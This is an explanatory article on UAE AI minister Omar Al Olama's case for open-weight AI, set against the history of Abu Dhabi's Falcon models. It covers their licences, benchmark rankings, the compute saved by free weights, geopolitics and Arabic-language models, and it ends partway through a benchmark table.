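# Omar Al Olama on open-source AI and the UAE's Falcon models

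## Al Olama's role and what Abu Dhabi released

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence, digital economy and remote work applications. Falcon is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write and translate. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, builds Falcon and has put the models online for download since 2023. Al Olama has publicly argued for releasing AI this way. But he is a minister in the federal government, while TII belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so his remarks are limited evidence about Falcon.

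### A federal minister and an Abu Dhabi laboratory

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, appointed Al Olama minister for AI in October 2017. Al Olama was 27 and the first person to hold such a post in any country. His portfolio expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, and in 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office.

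Al Olama is still the UAE's AI minister. He kept the post after Sheikh Mohammed set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026 (Ata, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). Combs (2026), in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*, gave his full title in July, as did Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) on 8 October. Ibrahim (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*, called him the UAE's AI minister on 14 October.

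The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own government, and Al Olama sits in the federal cabinet. The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body, oversees and funds TII. In a 2024 profile, TIME credited ATRC's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, with the decision to give Falcon away. The council had spent millions of dollars on the models. Al Bannai reasoned that if they were as good as the team's internal tests indicated, a free release would raise the country's credibility and attract talent. He told the magazine that two years earlier few people would have put the UAE "on the map of AI".

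The official announcements fit that account. When the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced the first open release, it quoted Al Bannai, TII's chief executive Ray Johnson and Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed an AI unit at the institute. The announcement does not mention Al Olama. He comments on Falcon as a federal minister discussing another government's laboratory, and he has no evident authority over what TII publishes next or on what terms.

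In February 2024 TII launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open generative AI, and pledged $300 million as a founding member. According to TII's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024), the foundation would involve developers, universities and companies in decisions about the models, provide computing resources and help adapt Falcon to particular industries. The money was for future projects, and TII gave no timetable for spending it. The launch took place at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, of which Al Olama had become vice-chair in 2021. The officials quoted were again Al Bannai and Johnson.

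Al Bannai's plan included both the open Falcon models and closed ones. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said in the same TIME profile. He counted it an advantage that the UAE was willing to use such data, including hospital records, to train future proprietary models for governments and companies.

### What it means to release a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. The "40B" in Falcon 40B means it has 40 billion parameters. Developers measure the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to suit a language or a task. The Abu Dhabi Media Office gave fine-tuning as the reason developers prefer models that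 come with their weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer publishes nothing else. In the strict sense, open-source AI also requires code and information about the training data, and all of these, including the weights, must be free to use, study, change and share. The distinction comes from ordinary software, where the source code is the text that programmers edit and the compiled program is what a computer runs. Weights resemble the compiled program in that someone who has only the weights can run and modify them but cannot see how the developer produced them or produce them again.

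TII (2023) made this distinction in the first Falcon licence, which defined "Source" to include training datasets and "Object" to include a trained model, and stated that Falcon came in object form only. TII has been less consistent in its publicity, and its launch post for the 2025 models calls them "open-source" in one paragraph and "open-weight" in another. Most officials and journalists use "open source" for any model that can be downloaded, and Al Olama may use it the same way.

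### From Falcon 40B to Falcon-H1R

Accounts differ on the year Falcon began, probably because the work spanned two. The institute's technical paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), says development began in August 2022 and training in December 2022. TII unveiled Falcon in March 2023 and released the weights of Falcon 40B in late May.

TII trained that model on one trillion tokens and a smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion. The smaller version could run on a good laptop. Falcon 180B followed in September 2023, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with about 15 times the computation used for Falcon 40B. Running it typically takes eight data-centre processors, so the free weights were of little direct use to people without access to such hardware.

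Most of the text came from RefinedWeb, about five trillion tokens of English web pages that TII had filtered and cleared of duplicates. Developers widely believed at the time that a strong model also needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. Almazrouei and colleagues tested this on small models of one to three billion parameters and found that well-filtered web text alone could do better than curated collections. Publishing that result helped other laboratories build their own models in a way that releasing the weights could not. The paper covers only this first stage of training and leaves aligning the models with users' wishes to future publications.

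After 2023, the models became much smaller and their training runs longer. Falcon 2 11B, released in May 2024, has 11 billion parameters. Falcon 3 followed in December 2024 in four sizes, from 1 to 10 billion parameters. TII said it trained Falcon 3 on 14 trillion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion for Falcon 2. Falcon 3 could run on a single graphics processor.

TII released Falcon-H1 in May 2025 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with the ones before it and takes a lot of computation on long texts. Falcon-H1 combines attention with a state space model, which keeps a compact running summary of the text and so needs less computation and memory as the text grows.

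The newest general model in TII's list of releases is Falcon-H1R 7B, from January 2026, which builds on Falcon-H1 and works through problems step by step. In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at the institute's AI centre, explained that one of its methods is to drop lines of reasoning in which the model has low confidence, which improves accuracy and reduces the number of tokens it generates. A compressed version that needs half the memory followed in February. TII has also released Arabic models. The most recent is for the Emirati dialect, and Alsuwaidi presented it in October in *Falcon-Emirati* (2026).

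### The rankings, then and now

Falcon was the leading downloadable model for a few months in 2023. Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard that scored them on a fixed set of tests. On 29 May, TII announced in *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that Falcon 40B had taken first place, ahead of Meta's LLaMA, including its 65-billion-parameter version. In October, Falcon 180B ranked first among pretrained open models, according to Alek Tarkowski's analysis for Open Future, *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023). Falcon's developers, Almazrouei and colleagues, placed it among the three best language models in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. They based this on tests they ran themselves, and wrote that Falcon "nears" PaLM-2 Large.

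TII had lost its lead by the spring of 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. In its *Falcon 2 11B* entry, as of June 2026, the model scored 110 against 167 for the best system and ranked 225th of 257. TII's models of May and September 2023 ranked 235th and 221st. The list mixes open and closed models of every size, and an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024 would rank low on it in any case. But Falcon 2 was only 33rd of 61 when it came out, and an open-weight model that Meta had released three weeks earlier scored 116.

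Since then TII has claimed first place within size classes, reporting that Falcon 3 led the Hugging Face leaderboard among open models of similar size. For Falcon-H1R, Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* gave a score of 88.1% on a 2024 American mathematics contest and reported better results than larger systems from Microsoft, Alibaba and NVIDIA. Hacid described the larger models as two to seven times its size. These launch figures support a claim about efficiency, but they do not show that Falcon again leads the open-weight field as a whole, where size still matters. In 2024 Al Bannai told TIME that he was working on a larger model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the biggest Falcon-H1 has less than a fifth of the parameters of Falcon 180B.

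### How open Falcon is

Falcon 40B carried a royalty clause at first. TII's original licence let researchers use the model for free but required commercial users to apply for permission. A company that got permission owed TII 10% of its revenue attributable to the model above $1 million a year, unless TII set another rate. At 10%, a firm that earned $3 million from a Falcon product in a year would have paid $200,000. The terms also covered models that other developers trained on Falcon's outputs. The Abu Dhabi Media Office had announced this release as "open source for research and commercial use".

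The royalty clause lasted about a week. On 31 May 2023 the institute waived the royalties and moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification (TII, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, 2023). Later accounts tend to omit the original licence. Tarkowski, for example, describes Falcon 40B as released under Apache from the start.

Falcon 180B never had an Apache licence, although some descriptions give it one. Almazrouei and colleagues may have added to the confusion. Their abstract puts all the models under "a permissive license", but a table in the same paper lists Apache 2.0 for the two smaller ones and a "responsible use license" for the largest. Falcon 180B's licence, the Falcon 180B TII License, reuses much of Apache's wording and adds restrictions. TII (2023) forbids companies to offer outside customers a shared service for running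 or fine-tuning the model without a separate agreement. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that a business may still build and sell products on Falcon 180B and run its own copy on rented machines.

Users must also follow TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which bans breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm people, and defaming or harassing others. The licence is otherwise irrevocable, but it depends on this policy, which TII can revise at any time, and users have to keep up with the changes.

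| Release | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B, at launch in May 2023 | TII Falcon LLM License 1.0 | Permission for commercial use; royalty above $1 million a year |
| Falcon 40B, from 31 May 2023 | Apache 2.0 | No royalty and no use policy |
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | Falcon 180B TII License 1.0 | Use policy; separate permission for shared hosting |
| Falcon 2 11B, May 2024 | TII Falcon License 2.0 | Apache-based, with a use policy |
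| Falcon 3, December 2024 | TII Falcon 3 License | Apache-based, with the same four bans |
| Falcon-H1, May 2025 | TII Falcon License | TII's own terms |

A licence that bans harmful uses or restricts hosting does not meet the established definition of open source, which does not allow limits on who may use software or for what purpose. Open Future's analysis reasonably distinguishes between the two restrictions. Some advocates of openness accept bans on harmful uses as a fair condition for sharing a powerful model. The hosting clause is harder to defend this way because it protects a commercial position. Tarkowski suspected that it favoured Amazon, whose cloud service offered Falcon 180B, but conceded that there was no public information about the arrangement.

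A licence covers only what the developer has published. The European Open Source AI Index, which has funding from the Dutch Research Council, checks the data, code, documentation and terms of AI models. In September 2025 the index's *Falcon* entry, which assessed the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1, listed freely available weights, a detailed model card and a paper describing the hardware and the fine-tuning data. The reviewers found no training code and only a small sample of the training data, and they judged the licence "not an open license". Their finding on training data relies on documentation of the 2023 models, so it is weak evidence of what went into Falcon-H1. It is well supported for the 2023 models, since TII published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the collection.

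Hacid has described the open release of Falcon-H1R as a commitment to accessibility and collaboration that gives developers and researchers advanced reasoning outside the large proprietary systems. Falcon does provide that access, but an outside team would still lack most of the data and the code needed to rebuild a Falcon model or check what it was trained on.

Another Abu Dhabi institution has published more. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six models called K2 Horizon, along with their training data and code, as Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). One of the six can run on a watch, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. The university made Al Olama chair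 of its advisory board in 2019.

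## His case for open models

Al Olama's case for open models is mainly about countries other than the UAE. He argues that some countries cannot build a large language model, so the UAE should build models that they can use. He has made this argument in short remarks since 2023, often while answering broader questions about the UAE's plans. He mentions openness or Falcon in only some of them.

### Building for countries that cannot

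Al Olama made an early version of this case in September 2023, about four months after TII released Falcon 40B. In Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers*, he said he wanted the UAE to provide "solutions for countries that are not able to develop AI solutions internally". Axios described this as an ambition to become the leading technology supplier to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Al Olama did not say in the quoted sentence whether the solutions would be open.

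He made much the same point to CNN in 2024. "Not every country can develop these systems or these tools," he told Gunia in *Oil-rich Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI leader*, and he said the UAE wanted to be able to "develop it for them". Gunia, not Al Olama, connects this aim with the open release of Falcon. A country could also develop AI for others by selling them a closed product.

At a World Economic Forum session in New York on 24 September 2024, Al Olama described Falcon as open source and said the UAE was looking at how to customise it for governments that could not build their own language model. He wanted them to be able to deploy their own AI tools and "iterate continuously on them". This is his clearest argument for openness. A government that holds a model's weights can keep changing it, or hire someone else to do so, without the limits that the owner of a closed model sets.

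He did not present the model as enough by itself. In the same session he talked about a data centre that he said the UAE had built in Kenya, a programme to teach people to code, and Nanda, a Hindi language model from the UAE. He advised other governments to invest in infrastructure, train their officials and check whether each use of AI made economic sense.

Five months earlier, on 19 April 2024, he gave an interview at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The introduction to the podcast version, POLITICO Tech's *One-on-one with the UAE's AI minister* (2024), credits the UAE with some of the world's biggest open-source models. The summary of the Atlantic Council's *UAE AI Minister Omar Al Olama on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the Global South, especially Africa, among his subjects. Neither the introduction nor the summary quotes him on open models.

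His reported remarks from 2026 are more general. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, he called India's aim of leading in transparent and open-source AI "reassuring", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. NDTV's *UAE Backs India's Transparent AI Push At Delhi Summit* paraphrased him as saying that India's approach could be a model for the Global South. According to Combs, he told a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July that AI must be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" and that technological infrastructure must spread throughout the world. He does not name Falcon in any of these reports. Al Bayan's account of his CNBC interview in October covers regulation and the accountability of AI companies but does not mention openness.

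### DeepSeek and the test of later releases

Al Olama said most about openness itself when he discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025, DeepSeek unsettled stock markets with a downloadable model that it had reportedly produced for about $6 million, using far fewer chips than comparable American systems. *What DeepSeek did is what Toyota did to the automotive industry* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025) reports his remarks at the AI Everything summit in Abu Dhabi on 4 February.

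He was cautious about the claims that had moved the markets, saying there were "so many questions" about what DeepSeek had really achieved. He thought it was worth noting that DeepSeek used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. But he called the model "a key changer for one reason, because it's open source".

But in Al Khawaldeh's paraphrase, he also warned that DeepSeek's open release could be a ploy to capture market share, and said that its importance would depend on whether later models were open too. If DeepSeek only wanted to "plant the flag" with a first open release, he said, this would be "a short-lived celebration". A week later, Al Bannai drew a different lesson, calling DeepSeek's emergence "fantastic news" because it showed that the race was wide open, according to Harris (2025), in *UAE to launch DeepSeek-inspired AI models*.

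Al Olama's test is sensible, because a newcomer can release one open model to attract attention and developers, then close the next one once it has customers. Other countries can plan around open models only if releases continue. But a company can pass the test and still want market share, because continued openness may be the better commercial strategy. Joseph Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said at a session Al Olama moderated in February 2026 that Alibaba releases its Qwen models openly and earns money when customers train and run models on its cloud (World Governments Summit, 2026).

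TII's record passes the test, though Al Olama did not apply it to Falcon in the remarks Al Khawaldeh reported. The institute has released new downloadable models every year since Falcon 40B, even after Falcon lost its lead in the rankings and TII had less publicity to gain from each release.

The result is less clear if the test also covers licence terms and model size. The general models after Falcon 40B are released under TII's own conditions, and none since 2023 has been close to the size of Falcon 180B. Al Bannai's plans for closed models suggest that TII may keep releasing small models openly while Abu Dhabi keeps its most valuable ones closed. It is also unclear whether the latest Arabic model, Falcon-Emirati, will be available to download. Al Bayan reported in October 2026 that users would reach it through TII's Falcon Chat service, and did not mention a download.

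### What free weights save, and what they leave to pay

The argument about countries that cannot build a model depends on how much of the cost a free download removes. Engineers' rules of thumb give a fair estimate.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If a government fine-tuned the finished model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, or roughly 75 million words of English, the number of parameters would stay the same, so the smaller amount of text would require 35,000 times less computation.

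Memory follows a simpler rule, which is the number of parameters times the bytes that store each one. Two bytes is a common choice.

| | Falcon with 7 billion parameters | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Original training text | 1.5 trillion tokens | 3.5 trillion tokens |
| Operations for original training | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations to fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
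| Saving in computation | 15,000 times | 35,000 times |
| Memory for the weights at two bytes each | 14 GB | 360 GB |

The saving is smaller for larger jobs, such as training a model in a language that barely appears in its original data, which can take billions of tokens. With 10 billion tokens, adapting Falcon 180B still takes only 1/350 of the computation needed to train it from scratch. A modest research grant could fund that, whereas the original training is a national project. Al Olama is right that a free model spares the recipient almost all of the computation, along with the work of collecting and filtering trillions of tokens.

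Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A ministry that handles 10,000 requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would process 10 million tokens a day. After 30 days it would have used as much computation as the fine-tuning did, and the total would keep growing. Matching the original training would take nearly 2,900 years at that rate, so the total is small by a developer's standards. The equipment is a harder obstacle for a poor country, because all 360 GB of Falcon 180B must be loaded into memory before the model can answer any questions.

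Fine-tuning needs even more memory, because the usual method adjusts every parameter and stores extra numbers for each one. At about 16 bytes per parameter, Falcon 180B would need some 2,900 GB. Other methods use less memory by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the originals unchanged, but the machine still has to hold the whole model.

TII's move to smaller models has supported Al Olama's argument more than its largest release did. Even the largest Falcon-H1 takes up only 68 GB, which fits on one large data-centre processor, so a ministry could afford to run it. The ministry would give up some ability and would still need engineers.

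Crystal Rugege, who directs a technology policy centre in Rwanda, said on a World Economic Forum panel with Al Olama that African start-ups had good ideas for generative AI but could take their pilots only so far because computing was "prohibitively expensive". Al Olama's references to data centres suggest he accepts that this cost remains. If so, the most helpful offer would be a model together with somewhere to run it, and open weights supply only the model.

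Two examples from that panel suggest different answers to whether a model's weights need to be open. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its own Llama models for download, described an assistant in Senegal that gives medical information in Wolof and other local languages. A former colleague had built it on open models, and LeCun said only open tools made it possible. Rugege described a translation system Rwanda was testing to help its roughly 70,000 community health workers use AI. The team had begun with OpenAI's closed GPT-4, and accuracy rose from about 8% to 71% in a year. Rugege did not say which model the team was using by then, but a closed model had at least been good enough to start with.

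### What came of the offers

The best-documented offers of Falcon to other governments date from February 2024, when ATRC signed memoranda of understanding with Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Al Olama did not sign the Serbian agreement. However, Ana Brnabić, then Serbia's prime minister, began her visit by meeting him to discuss AI, according to Beta Briefing's *Serbian Prime Minister at World Government Summit 2024 in Dubai*.

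Serbia agreed to support the adoption of Falcon and encourage Serbian organisations to join the Falcon Foundation, Business Wire reported. According to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia, UAE sign memorandum of understanding in field of artificial intelligence*, Brnabić said the purpose was to let research institutes, start-ups and others use the model. These groups could already have downloaded Falcon 40B without an agreement, so the memorandum could mainly offer them help with adopting it. Mihailo Jovanović, the Serbian minister who signed the memorandum, credited ATRC's expertise when he told GCC Business News that Serbia was "starting to use and apply" the models.

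There is little public evidence of what followed. The two governments signed another agreement in February 2026, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described as an exchange of expertise on modernising government. This shows that the relationship has lasted, but not that any Serbian office runs Falcon. GCC Business News reported that the state of São Paulo agreed to "explore and drive the adoption" of the models. The state produces about 30% of Brazil's economic output, so a working system there would be strong evidence for Al Olama's argument, but a memorandum is evidence only of interest.

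TII's claims about foreign use are broad. In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, Hacid said that schools, governments and businesses in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America had shown strong interest. Fast Company Middle East reported uses in more than ten sectors that had engaged over 500,000 "target users", a term that doesn't specify how many people use the results regularly. More concretely, the same article reported that Falcon models support AgriLLM, a project with the Gates Foundation to help farmers make decisions as the climate changes.

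Download counts are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* reported in February 2024 that millions of developers had downloaded Falcon. But a website counts requests for files, and one developer or automated system can make thousands. A whole ministry can also use a single copy that was counted only once.

Download counts are weak evidence of whether a country has gained the ability to build its own AI, because small tools that run inside other software can collect huge counts. Malin (2025), in *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads*, reported a February 2025 figure of 50.8 million downloads in 28 days for a model that detects pornographic and other unsuitable images. DeepSeek, then at the height of its fame, had 3.7 million in the same period. The image model comes from Falcons AI, a company in the emirate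 of Ras Al Khaimah that has no connection with TII's Falcon beyond the similar name.

### Whether free models buy influence

Even if Al Olama is right about cost, critics can object that releasing the models serves the UAE's own interests. Rest of World described the UAE as turning oil profits into "digital influence" by inviting other countries to build on its AI. Axios suggested that supplying the Global South might also help the UAE diverge from American foreign policy. The reasons Al Bannai gave for the release, credibility and talent, were also national interests.

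Abu Dhabi also has a commercial interest in Falcon. When TII made Falcon 40B open source, ATRC's investment arm offered to back promising ideas that used it, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). In November 2023, ATRC launched AI71, a company that sells products built on Falcon. Middle East AI News saw governments as an enormous market for such products and expected Abu Dhabi's official contacts to help AI71 reach them.

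Developing countries have reason to take the objection seriously. At the Geneva meeting where Al Olama called for AI that is open to the many, the South Centre, their intergovernmental think tank, warned that they risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems trained on their own national data (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Advocates offer open models as a remedy. Mittal (2026) found that speakers at the New Delhi summit presented open-source AI as a tool for sovereignty and a way for poorer countries to catch up.

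Al Olama has not answered the objection directly in these remarks. He came closest when he told Gregory (2026), in *UAE harnesses AI to slash bureaucracy and speed up public services*, that the UAE "does not choose sides" and can work with "east, west, north, and south". This claim of neutrality may reassure a government that does not want to depend on Washington or Beijing, but a neutral supplier also gains influence, and neutrality is part of what makes the UAE's offer attractive.

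A better reply is that recipients benefit whatever the motive. A government that has downloaded Falcon 40B can keep using it under the same licence if it quarrels with Abu Dhabi, and can switch to a rival's model when a better one appears. It has many to choose from. In Arab News' *As world fractures, experts weigh in on the politics of AI*, the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya praised Nvidia's open models in February 2026 and called the Chinese ones "just superb". With that much competition, giving away weights brings the UAE goodwill and attention but little power to coerce.

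The reply is weaker when the recipient relies on the UAE for more than the weights. Hacid told Rest of World that TII keeps the right to change its terms and is building tools to observe how people use Falcon. These give the institute little control over a copy of Falcon 40B on a ministry's own machines, but they matter more to a government that uses a service hosted in Abu Dhabi or needs Emirati engineers for each update. Al Olama's offer to customise Falcon for other governments could lead to either arrangement, and recipients would be safer if the offer included the training and equipment to maintain the model themselves.

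## Sovereign capability and Arabic-language models

Al Olama's offer to build models for other countries assumes that the UAE can build them. Emirati officials justify having that ability by arguing that a state should be able to build, run and change AI systems without permission from another state or company, which they call sovereign capability. They also argue that Arabic speakers need models made for them. When TII released Falcon-Emirati in October 2026, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, connected the two arguments, telling Al Bayan that sovereign capability requires models that understand language as people use it every day. But either claim could be true without the other, since a state could build its own model that works only in English, and a foreign company could make an excellent Arabic one.

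### What Al Olama has said on each

Al Olama has said little about language. In a September 2024 session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he named UAE models for Hindi, Arabic and climate as examples of "finding what are the gaps that exist today" and filling them. The Hindi model, Nanda, was the newest. He did not explain what existing models got wrong in Arabic. A few minutes later, he talked about adapting Falcon for other governments, not about Arabic.

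Al Olama said much more about the United States, mostly because of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, announced in April 2024. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. Gunia reported that the deal required G42 to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, reportedly including Huawei. In January 2024, a US congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied having any such links.

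At the Atlantic Council four days after the announcement, Al Olama compared the deal to a "marriage". He did not accept that it meant siding with Washington against Beijing, and said that excluding any party from the global AI conversation was "negative". By June he was more definite, telling Harris (2024), in *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI*, that the UAE had to be "selective of who we work with" and that he expected "complete alignment" with the US on AI. He said the two governments would discuss what the Americans were "comfortable that we do with other players around the world".

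He also told Gunia that the US "does not shy away" from telling countries to "choose sides" on this technology. He said the UAE works with partners at the frontier and plays "by the rules that are set by the market leaders".

In an interview on CNN's *Connect the World* on 14 June 2024, Al Olama promised to keep the UAE "the most reliable partner for the U.S." As evidence, he cited more than 50 years of partnership and the UAE's US-supplied F-16 fighters. He also wanted the country to develop advanced semiconductors, and listed its political stability, energy supply and transport links as advantages. But he imagined doing this with the Americans, "if we were able to strike a deal". He did not mention Falcon or Arabic.

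These remarks support partnership rather than sovereign capability in the strict sense. Al Olama described a country that gets the best technology because its supplier trusts it, and that accepts conditions in return. That description is hard to reconcile with his 2026 statement that the UAE "does not choose sides", unless he was referring to diplomacy in general rather than advanced chips. Al Bannai has argued for sovereignty more directly. Al Bayan quoted him in October as saying that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities.

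### How much of Falcon the UAE controls

How much freedom the UAE has depends on which part of the system is in question: chips, cloud services, weights, data or staff.

TII trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second. If they ran at half that speed, the 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations that the model needed would have taken about ten weeks. TII rented the chips through Amazon's cloud service, so either American company or the US government could have stopped the work during that time, but none of them can take back the finished weights.

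Buying the chips also requires American permission. Since October 2023, the US has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. When Harris asked about reports that Washington was slowing sales to the region, Al Olama replied that the UAE would "love to not be put in a bucket with other countries". In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. This is far more computing power than Falcon 180B used.

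Open release has helped the UAE most with model weights, including those released by others. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters built on Qwen 2.5, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. A flagship Emirati model was therefore based on a Chinese one, a year after Al Olama spoke of being selective about Chinese partners. The university keeps its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba does, whereas Huawei hardware needs spare parts and updates from Huawei. But Alibaba chose the training data, and the university cannot count on Alibaba to release the next version. The university's own K2 Horizon models reduce this dependence because their training data and code are public.

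TII filtered Falcon's English web text itself, but the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive run by an American non-profit. At the Atlantic Council, Al Olama said "We were at one point a wild, wild West" and predicted that developers would find it much harder to collect everything on the internet. If he is right, text that only the UAE holds, including government records and material in Emirati Arabic, will become more valuable.

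The UAE's supply of skilled staff is harder to assess. Al Olama has said that 120,000 people in the UAE worked in AI or related jobs in 2023, up from 30,000 two years earlier. That count must include many people who could not train a large model. He told Harris that he was not worried about a shortage because of "the snowballing of the talent that has moved into the UAE". But those workers could also leave, and open weights do not replace engineers who know how to produce the next model.

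Under the strict definition, the UAE has two of the three abilities. It can run and change Falcon without anyone's permission, but it cannot train a large successor without American chips. It also does not rely only on its own models, since Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Al Olama's description of a country that plays by the market leaders' rules is more accurate than talk of full independence. Falcon gives the UAE a fallback, because if a supplier cut it off, the country would still have a working model and people who know how to improve it.

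### Why Arabic is hard for language models

TII trained the first Falcon models mostly on English, with a smaller share of other European languages and no Arabic. It launched an Arabic version two years later, in May 2025, when Al Bannai said he was proud "to finally bring Arabic to Falcon", according to The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project*. So the need for Arabic models cannot explain the original decision to build and release Falcon.

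Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but accounts for less than 1% of web pages, so developers have little text to train on. Machine-translating English text gives them more, but it also brings in English phrasing and assumptions about daily life.

Arabic's structure adds to the problem. A single word can express a whole sentence, such as *wasayaktubunaha*, which means "and they will write it". Writers also usually leave out short vowels, so the same three letters can mean "he wrote" or "books", and a model has to infer which from context. Software splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. If developers built that vocabulary from European languages, the software breaks Arabic words into many small fragments. The model then needs more computation for each sentence and can process less text at once.

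Dialects are the biggest difficulty. Schools, newspapers and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, but people talk in dialects that have no standard spelling. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues had native speakers write the same 3,471 conversations in standard Arabic and in the dialects of 13 countries. Only 39% of the distinct words in the dialect versions also appeared in the standard ones. A model trained on newspapers will not have seen many of the other dialect words.

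*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) found the same weakness in academic and professional subjects. Its developers translated about 3,000 multiple-choice questions by hand into five dialects, including Emirati, and tested 19 open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters on them. Results varied substantially between dialects.

### From Jais to Falcon-Emirati

Jais was the UAE's first prominent Arabic model. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the G42 subsidiary Inception and the American chip company Cerebras released it in 2023, and trained it on both Arabic and English. Press reports sometimes confuse the Jais and Falcon families, and Harris credited Falcon 2 to G42 instead of TII. The distinction matters because Microsoft's conditions applied to G42, not to TII.

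Some later Jais models were built on Meta's Llama 2. Jais 2 comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The university and Abu Dhabi's Inception42 presented Jais 3 in October 2026. Arafa (2026) writes in *Talking your language* that the Jais platform can transcribe standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries.

TII took a cheaper route with Falcon Arabic in May 2025. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai et al., 2025) describes how TII further trained an existing Falcon model with 7 billion parameters, using only text that people had originally written in Arabic. TII first extended the model's vocabulary to cover Arabic, then trained it on general knowledge and dialect-rich text, and then on mathematics, code and reasoning.

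Boussaha and colleagues recommend this approach to start-ups, university laboratories and others with small budgets. Their advice weakens the link between the two official arguments. If a small team can adapt an open model to Arabic, Arabic speakers do not need their governments to train one from scratch, as long as someone keeps releasing good open models.

Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026, with up to 34 billion parameters. It can take in 256,000 tokens at once. In TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*, Hacid said this lets users analyse entire legal cases or medical histories, which had been impractical in Arabic.

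Falcon-Emirati is a 7-billion-parameter model that adapts Falcon-H1 Arabic to the Emirati dialect. Al Bayan reported that TII trained it on authentic Emirati material, standard Arabic texts about Emirati culture and heritage, and artificial examples based on language resources made for the dialect. TII released two companion models at the same time. One transcribes speech in Emirati, standard Arabic and four European languages, and the other reads Arabic text in images and documents.

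### How the models score

TII says its Arabic models lead their field, but it helped to build several of the tests that support the claim.

| Test | Who built it | How it is scored | Arabic-focused models | General models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | TII researchers, with Hugging Face | Average over several Arabic tests | Falcon-H1 Arabic 34B: 75.36% | Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B: lower |
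| HELM Arabic | Stanford University, with the company Arabic.AI | Average over seven tests | Arabic.AI's own closed model: first | Qwen3 235B: 78.6%, best open-weight model |
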